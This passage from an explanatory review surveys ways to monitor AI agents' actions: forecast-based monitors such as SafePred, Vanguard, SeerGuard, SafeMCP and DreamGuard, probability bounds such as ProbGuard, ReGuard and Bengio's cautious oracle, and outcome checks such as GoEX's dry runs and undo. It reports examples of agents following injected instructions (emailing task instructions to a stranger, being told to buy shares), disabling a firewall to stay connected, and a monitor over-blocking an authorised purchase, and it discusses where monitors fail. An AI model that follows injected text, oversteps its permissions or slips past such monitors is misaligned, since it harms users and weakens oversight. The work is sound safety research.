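The agent reads the guidance, rewrites its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. In the Python case, the short-term prediction would be that the version changes and the code runs. The long-term prediction should mention the package manager, and the guidance could then recommend a virtual environment.

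In one published case, a script needed an administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt, and sent the action back to the agent. The agent then stopped at the prompt and waited for the user. The forecast covered the agent's next move as well as the computer's response.

SafePred's threshold in the published cases is 0.7. Every action it sent back scored 0.8, and every replacement scored 0. One action it sent back would have emailed the task instructions to a stranger, following an instruction in a document. Another was a repeated click on "Edit bookmark" by an agent stuck in a loop. Both got the same score because any unproductive step violates SafePred's general policy. SafePred therefore partly checks the quality of the agent's work, which matters when interpreting its test results.

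SafePred predicts the next screen in detail and describes the longer term only in general terms. Chen and colleagues rejected simulating the task step by step, with each predicted screen as the starting point for the next prediction, because the simulation drifts away from reality. If each predicted screen had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten screens in a ten-step simulation would be right only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. An attacker can also plant instructions at any stage, such as in an email that arrives tomorrow, and a simulation that starts from today's screen won't include them.

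Skipping the intermediate steps avoids this accumulation of errors, but it makes the forecast vague. A prediction that an action will eventually cause trouble is much harder to check than a predicted screen, which anyone can compare with the real one a moment later.

### Most of the gain came on immediate risks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, WASP and OS-Harm, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. WASP tests web agents against prompt injection on GitHub and Reddit, and they classed all of its risks as immediate. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks, and they used the 100 that involve either prompt injection or the agent's own misbehaviour. They classed 44 of these as delayed risks, using criteria such as whether the action makes later problems harder to detect or human review more difficult.

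The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. The first number in each cell is how many tasks the agent carried out without violating a policy, and the second is how many it completed. The HarmonyGuard monitor checks the agent's output against policies and gives corrective feedback, but doesn't forecast consequences.

| | WASP, immediate (84 tasks) | OS-Harm, immediate (56 tasks) | OS-Harm, delayed (44 tasks) |
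|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 46 / 53 | 46 / 12 | 41 / 10 |
| Generic safety prompt | 65 / 46 | 51 / 15 | 44 / 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 78 / 64 | 52 / 21 | 41 / 3 |
| SafePred | 82 / 82 | 55 / 24 | 44 / 11 |

The figure of 11 completed tasks is the OS-Harm total minus the immediate-risk tasks. Chen and colleagues report 35.0% for that cell, but this is the rate for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%.

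The largest safety gain was on WASP, where compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, or by 36 tasks. HarmonyGuard achieved 32 of those 36 without a forecast, so forecasting can't explain most of the improvement. On the 44 tasks that test the delayed risks motivating SafePred, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, a difference of three tasks. If each of those three had an even chance of complying, all three would comply by luck one time in eight. The three also may not be independent, because the 44 tasks are 22 scenarios in two versions each.

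The generic safety prompt also reached 44 out of 44, but the agent completed only one task with it. The agent completed 11 with SafePred, about the same as with no monitor. Task completion is the better argument for SafePred on delayed risks, because an agent is of little use if it avoids harm by getting almost nothing done.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of SafePred to see what each contributed. Without long-term prediction, compliance on the delayed risks fell to 41 tasks, the same as with no monitor. This is consistent with the forecast causing the improvement, but the result again depends on three tasks.

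Forecasting made little difference when the systems only had to label individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's much larger lead in completed WASP tasks, 82 to 64, is therefore probably due more to its guidance than to better detection.

The tests may also be too easy to show what forecasting can do. The agent complied on 41 of the 44 delayed-risk tasks without any monitor, which left little room for improvement. Some of those tasks involve sending API keys or a confidential spreadsheet, where a monitor could plausibly detect the problem from the action itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms.

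SafePred nearly doubled the tokens (units of text a model processes) used per task on OS-Harm and roughly tripled the average latency, though HarmonyGuard was just as slow. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples from OS-Harm to imitate the larger models' forecasts. With this model as the monitor, the agent complied on 94 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks and completed 23, compared with 99 and 35 for the full version.

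### Training the forecast to help the judgement

SafePred's comparison with HarmonyGuard can't isolate the value of forecasting because the two systems differ in other ways, and Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist when the predictions were corrupted. Xiong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same monitor with and without a forecast.

The JANUS training method teaches one model to read the trajectory so far and write a short prediction of what will happen next. The model then uses both the trajectory and the prediction to judge whether the situation is safe. The training data consist of about 75,000 examples from simulated agent runs. A language model labeled these examples for safety and summarized what actually happened next.

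During training, the model earns a reward for each forecast $S$:

$$r(S) = (1-w)\,\text{Sim}(S, S^*) + w\,u(S)$$

Here $S^*$ is the summary of what actually happened, and $\text{Sim}$ measures how closely the forecast matches it. The term $u(S)$ is the average score of the safety judgements the model makes after reading the forecast, and depends mainly on whether those judgements are correct. The weight $w$ sets the balance between $\text{Sim}$ and $u(S)$. An accurate forecast can therefore earn only a modest reward if the details it describes don't help the model judge safety.

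Xiong and colleagues tested the resulting monitor, Vanguard, on four benchmarks. On average, attacks succeeded or unsafe outcomes occurred 7.1% of the time with Vanguard, compared with 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with no defence. The biggest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests planning over long computer tasks. The failure rate there was 84.2% with no monitor, 32.3% with the best alternative and 7.5% with Vanguard.

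The comparisons between versions of Vanguard used three of the four benchmarks:

| Version of the monitor | Average rate of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Full version | 7.2% |
| Forecast omitted when judging | 12.3% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% |
| Forecast replaced by the true future | 5.2% |

Omitting the forecast could hurt partly because the model was trained with one. The version with no forecasting training didn't have that problem but did even worse, which is good evidence that learning to forecast helped. The version given the true future shows that better forecasts could reduce failures further, but only by about two percentage points on these tests.

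When Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts only for resembling the true future, unsafe outcomes doubled, and the agent completed 35% of the harmless tasks on one benchmark instead of 68%. Training the forecast and the judgement separately led to even more unsafe outcomes, at 25.4%.

Vanguard also needed most of a trajectory to work well. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 28.0% when Vanguard had only the first quarter, 17.5% when it had the first half, and 7.2% when it had the full trajectory. Some of the danger was predictable early, but much of the protection depended on evidence that appeared later.

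### Phones and tool servers

Agents that use phones often work on live accounts, where one tap can make a payment or delete data. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks at the current screen and the proposed tap, then describes the next screen in words and judges whether it is safe. They chose words over a generated image because images take more computation and most visual details don't affect safety.

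SeerGuard first screens the user's instruction, but its tests suggest that this step catches few of the risky tasks. Yu and colleagues sorted the 150 high-risk tasks in a phone benchmark by hand and found that only 14 had a harmful instruction. In the other 136, the instruction looked harmless and the risk arose while the agent carried it out. For example, a user asked the agent to check the latest post in a photo app, and the post contained an instruction to buy 100 shares in Nvidia. SeerGuard stopped the agent from opening the trading app.

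Yu and colleagues use a combined score that penalises both completing dangerous tasks and refusing harmless ones. With most of the weight on danger, SeerGuard lowered the score of an agent built on the model Qwen3-VL from 0.347 to 0.135. The scores at different weights imply that, with SeerGuard, the agent completed 19 of the 150 high-risk tasks instead of 65, but refused 17 of the 100 low-risk tasks instead of none. Judging each tap accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since that stage alone lowered the score to 0.141.

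SeerGuard's forecasting model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Each check took about 1.7 seconds.

SeerGuard's training data also show how a forecast monitor can go wrong by neglecting authorisation. In one example, a user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent proposes to click the checkout button. The predicted result is a payment page, and the training label is "unsafe" on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised, even though the user asked for the purchase. An action monitor that read the request would probably allow the click, or at most ask the user to confirm the price.

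*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to decide which tools an agent can choose from. Its monitor runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software. When the agent calls a tool, the monitor predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. A critical state is acceptable in itself but makes a dangerous action available. The monitor blocks calls that it predicts will lead to unsafe states. If a tool would be dangerous in the predicted state, the monitor also removes it from the agent's next list of tools.

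In one example, an agent with access to an administrator's account disables a firewall to keep its connection open. If the monitor has already removed the tool that disables the firewall, the agent instead opens the specific ports it needs and can keep working without first proposing something dangerous and being refused. Removing tools in advance suits agents with many narrow tools. But an agent that works through a command line has one tool that can do almost anything, and removing it would usually end the task.

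Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 instructions that carry a risk of accidental harm. With SafeMCP, GPT-4o's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. AgentMonitor, the action monitor from 2023, reached a safety score of 0.81 with the same usefulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more usefulness under SafeMCP, falling from 0.54 to 0.42. SafeMCP had an advantage over AgentMonitor because Wang and colleagues built its training data with tools from ToolEmu.

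### DreamGuard's cheaper forecast

Writing a forecast for every action is slow. *DreamGuard*, which combines an immediate hazard score with the risk accumulated over a task, avoids this delay by predicting a list of numbers instead of text.

Lin and colleagues use an unmodified language model to convert the observation and the proposed action into numerical summaries. A small recurrent network then combines these summaries with its memory of the task so far and predicts the state after the action. The network updates this fixed-size memory at each step, so it doesn't have to reprocess the history as the task grows longer.

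Lin and colleagues first trained this network on recorded trajectories to predict the numerical summary of the next observation. They then trained it to recognise danger, using one label for actions that would cause harm immediately and another for steps that lead up to harm. The second label is 1 for the hazardous step and the step just before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that. The network therefore learns to warn of approaching harm, but gets no direct training signal about harm more than three steps away.

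DreamGuard averages about 25 milliseconds per check. In tests by Lin and colleagues, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds, so DreamGuard was about 424 times faster on average. They trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard recall | DreamGuard false-positive rate | SafePred recall | SafePred false-positive rate |
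|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

These rates count whole trajectories. DreamGuard did best on held-out cases from the benchmark that supplied its training data. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection against agents that use tools, it flagged almost three in ten harmless trajectories, a rate that would be hard to tolerate in everyday use. Its early warnings also transferred poorly. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of harmful SafetyDrift trajectories, but in only 34.8% of those in ASSE-Security, a broader set of security tests. SafePred's low recall should be interpreted with some caution because Chen and colleagues designed it for screen-based agents with written policies.

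Forecasting seems to help DreamGuard. When Lin and colleagues had it score the current state instead of the predicted one, its false-positive rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, and its recall barely changed.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the run stayed safe in 35 of 48 harmful cases with DreamGuard, 20 with SafePred and 9 with no monitor. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard, 35 with SafePred and 49 with no monitor. However, with TS-Guard, which judges each step without a world model, the run stayed safe in 32 harmful cases, only three fewer than with DreamGuard, and the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks.

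DreamGuard trades explanation for speed. Its forecast is a list of numbers, so a person can't read it and spot a mistaken assumption, and the agent gets no advice about a safer alternative. A developer could run DreamGuard on every action and have a language model write a forecast only for those it flags, much as Anthropic's classifier reserves careful reasoning for suspicious actions. That would restore the explanation and add only a little time, but the language model would never be run on the harmful actions that DreamGuard missed.

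## The case for calculating the probability of harm

Some researchers want a monitor to calculate the probability of harm, rather than a score like SafePred's or DreamGuard's. A score of 0.8 from either system doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. An operator can weigh a probability against the size of the loss and check it against how often harm occurs. In some cases, a proof can also put an upper limit on the probability.

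### When blocking is worth its cost

A forecast monitor blocks an action when its expected harm exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, and the right threshold is the cost of blocking. Let $p$ be the probability that an action leads to harm, $L$ the loss if it does, and $c$ the cost of blocking it, which includes delay, the user's attention and useful work left undone. Allowing the action costs $pL$ on average and blocking it costs $c$ either way, so the monitor should block when

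$$pL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an agent proposes to restart a company's main database. The restart has a 3% chance of causing an outage, an outage would mean a loss of 1,000, and blocking the restart would mean a loss of 10. The expected loss from restarting is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, which is more than 10, so the monitor blocks the restart. It would allow the restart only if the chance of an outage were 1% or less. For an action that could cause a loss of 100,000, the limit would be 0.01%, so a single probability threshold for every action makes little sense.

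The monitor can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to investigate first. If a check could establish for certain whether the restart would cause an outage, the monitor would have to block only 3% of the time, for an average loss of 0.3. The check is worth making if it adds a loss of less than 9.7.

The rule assumes that no harm follows a block. If harm would still occur with probability $q$ after a block, the monitor should block only when $(p-q)L > c$. The rule also doesn't account for whether the agent had permission to act, unless someone counts overreach itself as a loss.

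### ProbGuard and the unattended stove

The hard part is finding $p$. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, estimates it from records of an agent's past runs.

An expert first chooses the facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%. More generally,

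$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$, $n_i$ is the number of all moves out of $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $s_i$. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never appeared in the records.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It reflects the agent's behavior as well as the environment, because the recorded moves include the agent's choices.

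A chain with four states is small enough to solve by hand. The probabilities here are invented:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| $K$: stove on, robot in the kitchen | $D$ (50%) or $A$ (50%) |
| $A$: stove on, robot away for under ten minutes | $K$ (80%) or $F$ (20%) |
| $D$: stove off, dinner finished | Stays in $D$ |
| $F$: stove on, robot away for ten minutes | Stays in $F$, the unsafe state |

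Let $h_K$ and $h_A$ be the chances of ever reaching $F$ from $K$ and $A$. Then

$$h_K = 0.5\,h_A, \qquad h_A = 0.8\,h_K + 0.2$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $h_A = 0.4\,h_A + 0.2$, so $h_A = 1/3$ and $h_K = 1/6$. A one-step forecast would give a risk of 20% from $A$ and zero from $K$. The true figures are higher because the robot can come back and then leave again.

ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold $\theta$. That chance is 83% in $K$ and 67% in $A$. With $\theta = 0.7$, ProbGuard intervenes once the robot has left the kitchen, and with $\theta = 0.9$ it intervenes while the robot is still at the stove. It can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt and leave the agent free to turn off the stove and carry on.

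Wang, Wei and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strict threshold prevented most of the harm but also kept most of the work from getting done. Giving a warning at the same threshold was a much better compromise.

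They also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, where it warned of the violation in all seven scenarios. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. At $\theta = 0.5$ it flagged 75% of the safe drives, and at $\theta = 0.7$ it flagged all of them.

These thresholds fit badly with the expected-loss rule. A threshold of 0.3 means acting only when the chance of a violation exceeds 70%, which makes sense only if an interruption is 70% as bad as the violation. If a violation meant a loss of 1,000 and blocking meant a loss of 10, $\theta$ would have to be 0.99, and ProbGuard would have flagged every safe drive. Its probabilities were useful as a warning signal in this test, but an operator couldn't have used them directly in the rule.

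ProbGuard can come with a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the calculated probability $\hat{p}$ will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the driving model needs between 185 and 1,016 runs, even for a weaker form of the guarantee. The household models need between 530 and about 100,000. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. An error of 10 points is far too large for the database example, where the monitor has to distinguish 3% from 1%. Reducing the error to one point would take about a hundred times as many runs, because the number of runs grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

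### Replacing a risky action with a safe one

Blocking an action is a bad response when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car is heading for an obstacle and the monitor only blocks the agent's next steering command, the car crashes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) adapts the safety filter used in control engineering, which replaces a dangerous command with a safe one.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates a distance from failure instead of a probability. A margin function $\ell(s)$ measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. If an agent has to keep a bank balance above some limit, the margin is the balance minus the limit. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does everything it can to stay safe:

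$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure is already unavoidable.

Trying every policy is impossible, so ReGuard relies on a recursion. The value of an action is the smaller of two numbers, the margin just after the action and the expected safety value of the state $s'$ that it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\left\{\ell(s'),\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\}, \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

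Suppose a user has \$900, wants to keep at least \$500, and will pay \$300 in rent tomorrow. The agent proposes to buy a \$250 chair.

| Action | Margin today | Margin after rent | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the \$250 chair | 150 | −150 | −150 |
| Buy an \$80 chair | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Buy nothing | 400 | 100 | 100 |

ReGuard allows an action if its $Q$ is positive. Otherwise it replaces the action with the one that has the highest $Q$, so here it would buy nothing. Buying the cheaper chair would also have been safe, and closer to what the user wanted, but ReGuard selects the replacement based only on safety.

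Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate these values from text descriptions. It learned by trial and error in simulators that measured the actual margin. In the first driving test, each system did all the steering itself:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard's method with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
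| Small model trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other driving agents, intervening only when it predicted failure. All three agents had their highest success rate with ReGuard. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise whether the next action would cause a failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car. The agents reached the goal no more often than they did without it. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier detected danger too late for the car to recover. This is good evidence for looking several steps ahead, at least where the danger builds up physically.

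ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions that it then failed to recover from. The recursion can also hide rare disasters, because it averages over possible futures. If an action has a 97% chance of a safety value of 20 and a 3% chance of −200, the average is 13.4, so ReGuard could allow it. The expected-loss rule would block the action if the loss from the disaster were large enough.

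ReGuard's result on the shopping test was less impressive. It kept seven of eight carts within a \$50 budget, but so did GPT-4o with no special training.

ReGuard also depends on a fixed definition of failure and a reliable simulator of outcomes, and few agents that work with files and email have either. It can replace an action with one the user hasn't authorised. Few people would object to a guardrail that steers a car away from a wall, but one that cancelled a user's order to protect their account balance would be overreaching in the way action monitors are meant to prevent.

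### Guaranteed safe AI

Two papers from 2024 set out a more ambitious version of this approach. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

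Their design has three components:

- **A world model** describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the model is uncertain about.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks an output or a whole system against the specification, using the world model.

The verifier might produce a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases. No output takes effect without the verifier's approval.

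The strength of the guarantee depends on how well people understand the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A language-model forecaster is roughly a trained black-box simulator, which is level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to fully audit a model of causes and effects.

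### A cautious bound on harm

A verifier also has to work when nobody knows which world model is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. If the member with the true theory is in the minority, a vote can miss the danger. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe but may rule out almost everything. The paper's compromise is to use the estimate from the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

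In the database example, the monitor might have three theories about the standby server. The evidence so far gives each theory a probability, called its posterior. These numbers are invented:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of outage if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standby works | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The standby is out of date | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| The standby is broken | 2% | 15% | 0.30% |

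The products add up to 0.79%, the average chance of an outage. The expected loss is therefore 7.9, less than the loss of 10 from blocking, so a monitor that used the average would allow the restart. Bengio and colleagues' first method instead uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that estimate is 5%, so the expected loss is 50 and the monitor blocks the restart. They prove that, after enough independent observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the estimate this method selects.

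An agent's observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. For this case, the monitor ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest estimate among the theories it kept, a set written $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it drops the broken standby and arrives at 5%. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it keeps all three theories and arrives at 15%. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $x$ is the situation and proposed action, then

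$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$. Here $P(\tau^*)$ is the probability that the monitor gave the true theory before it saw any data.

This condition is demanding. A monitor with many theories can give each one only a small starting probability, so $\alpha$ has to be tiny and the monitor has to account for even far-fetched theories.

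Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with ten slot machines, where a payout above a certain size makes the machine explode and ends the game. An agent that seeks high payouts is drawn towards danger. The monitor started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the monitor rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the monitor performed about as well as one that used the plain average. The experiment shows the trade-off between safety and earnings, but it gives no clear reason to prefer the bound to the average.

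The cautious approach can help protect records of harm from tampering. As long as the recording system works, the data fit both the theory that harm is what happened and the theory that harm is what the system recorded. The monitor would probably keep both theories, so it could block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### What LawZero and ARIA have built

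Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop this line of work. It has received C\$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

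The guardrail would use LawZero's "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely events are but has no goals of its own. A predictor with goals could skew its estimates to bring about the outcomes it favored. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, argues formally that a predictor without goals is very unlikely to become dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main design choices. Training separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the system for the effects its answers have on the world.

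LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but not ordinary errors, and an ordinary error about a database restart does just as much damage. LawZero's case for the guardrail is still mainly theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

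The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began with a more concrete plan. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, aimed to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA wanted to show how to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that identifies and reduces the risks of other agents (ARIA, 2025). It planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper.

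ARIA stopped the selection for that award in November 2025 because it now expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the capabilities soon, which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable. It has since focused more on software tools for the formal side of the work and shifted its applications towards cybersecurity. Better models may well make proofs easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

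### Harms outside the model

The main objection to all these proposals is that a guarantee holds only inside the model and for harms that someone has specified. In the stove example, the only unsafe state is a ten-minute absence. If a pan of oil catches fire after three minutes, the calculated risk doesn't change, because the chain has no state for oil. Recording more runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't fix this. Wang, Wei and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states, or cases where the risk depends on history that the states leave out.

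Specifying harm is just as difficult. A proof that an agent will never delete a file on the backup list does not protect a backup missing from the list. A broader rule, such as "never cause harm", would cover that file, but no one knows how to express it precisely enough for a proof. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the monitor could keep several interpretations of a rule written in ordinary language and give each a probability, as it does with theories about the world. They leave the method for later work.

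Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, for instance, a proof covering 100 steps should have at least a 37% chance of holding. Human behaviour is too complex to predict, so the model can list a range of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets regulators and the public see and challenge those assumptions.

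They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an agent needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm across everything that might happen. It also doesn't help with ordinary accidents, such as the forgotten backups, where the monitor lacks a fact that nobody wrote down.

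The reply about explicit assumptions is stronger, though it supports narrow guarantees better than general ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. In that case, people can list the harms and engineers control most of the system. A guarantee would be much harder to give for an agent with access to a company's servers.

For systems like that, they recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup system if any appear. This check compares the model's predictions with what happened, so it can reveal a mistaken prediction only after the action has run.

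## The case for judging what happened when the action ran

An outcome monitor judges an action after it has run, so it doesn't have to predict what the action will do. It still has to decide whether the result is bad, but a forecast monitor has to do both.

Checking a result is also often easier than checking a proposal. Someone who can't read code can still see that a web page shows the wrong price. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument for AI agents in *GoEX*. People find code hard to understand, yet the usual safeguard is to have them approve it before it runs. Patil and colleagues proposed "post-facto validation", in which people judge the output instead. They compared this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but accepted that the comparison has limits. For an audit report, checking the process may be better,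 since a finished report can look fine even if the auditor never opened the accounts.

By the time an outcome monitor checks a bad action, the action has already done its damage. The case for outcome monitors therefore depends on running actions in ways that keep the damage small or reversible.

### Dry runs and test copies

In a dry run, a service processes a request without changing anything and reports what would have happened. Amazon's cloud platform AWS offers dry runs for some requests, as does Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. A dry run is still a prediction, but the service makes it using its own code and real data. A language model asked whether `/data/old` contains backups may have to guess, whereas a good dry run of deleting that directory would list every file in it.

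How much a dry run reveals depends on what the service's developers built. Some dry runs show only whether a request would succeed, which is little help when a successful deletion is the problem. Patil and colleagues suggest that services also show the state an agent's actions would produce, so the user can approve it before it becomes final.

Running the action in a copy of the environment gives stronger evidence. GoEX, a program Patil and colleagues built to execute agents' actions, uses copies to test whether an action can be undone. For a file operation, a language model proposes an undo action and writes a test. GoEX then copies the folder into an isolated container and runs the action followed by the undo. If the folder's contents don't match the original afterwards, the undo doesn't work, and the user learns this before the agent touches the real files.

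Copying a large database takes a lot of resources, so GoEX has the language model write a minimal version instead. Testing on this small version can miss a faulty undo. Suppose an agent wants to set every price in a shop to \$10, and its proposed undo sets every price to \$12. The undo works in a test database with a single \$12 product, but it would leave nearly all the prices wrong in the real database, which has 5,000 products at different prices.

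A monitor can use the same kind of sandbox copy to judge the action itself, and some researchers have tried replacing forecasts with the results of sandbox runs. This works best when the copy contains everything that matters, as it often does for a code change with a good set of tests.

### Staged release and undo

Some problems appear only in the real environment, and a staged release limits the damage they do. A developer might send an agent's change to 1% of users, watch for errors, and widen the release if none appear. If the monitor detects a bad change at this stage, the other 99% of users never receive it.

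The first stage of a staged release has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a faulty change makes one request in 1,000 fail, a stage of 500 independent requests has a 61% chance of showing no failures, since $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. With 3,000 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. Staged release suits changes that affect many people in the same way, but it can't be used for a single email or bank transfer. For those, the best a developer can do is hold the message or payment for a while before it goes out.

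Undo can repair damage after a full release. GoEX can run a second action that cancels the first, or it can return to a saved version. For databases, returning to a saved version relies on transactions, which are groups of changes that the database makes permanent or discards together. GoEX leaves the transaction open while the user inspects the result, then commits the changes or rolls them back. The database guarantees the rollback, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. Running a cancelling action avoids the wait but relies on the language model to write that action correctly.

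For files, GoEX uses the version-control system Git and confines the agent to a folder that Git tracks. For online services, it keeps a list of requests, each paired with the request that undoes it. When a request isn't on the list, GoEX asks the language model how to undo it and records whether the answer worked, so the model should be wrong about each request at most once.

Even a simple reverse action can go wrong. A sent Slack message can be reversed by deleting it, but the delete command may also take the number of messages to remove, and with the wrong number it would delete other messages too. Developers who need more assurance can write the reverse actions themselves and restrict the agent to requests that have a reverse action.

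For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues recommend "damage confinement", which means limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that needs to send a Slack message gets the credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of an agent making bank transfers.

*GoEX* describes a design and working code but gives no figures for how often the generated undo actions succeed. Still, Anthropic's auto mode already relies on the same principle when it leaves edits inside the project folder unchecked. This works well for a draft but less well for a file that takes effect as soon as it changes, such as the settings of a running service.

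### Reviewing finished sessions

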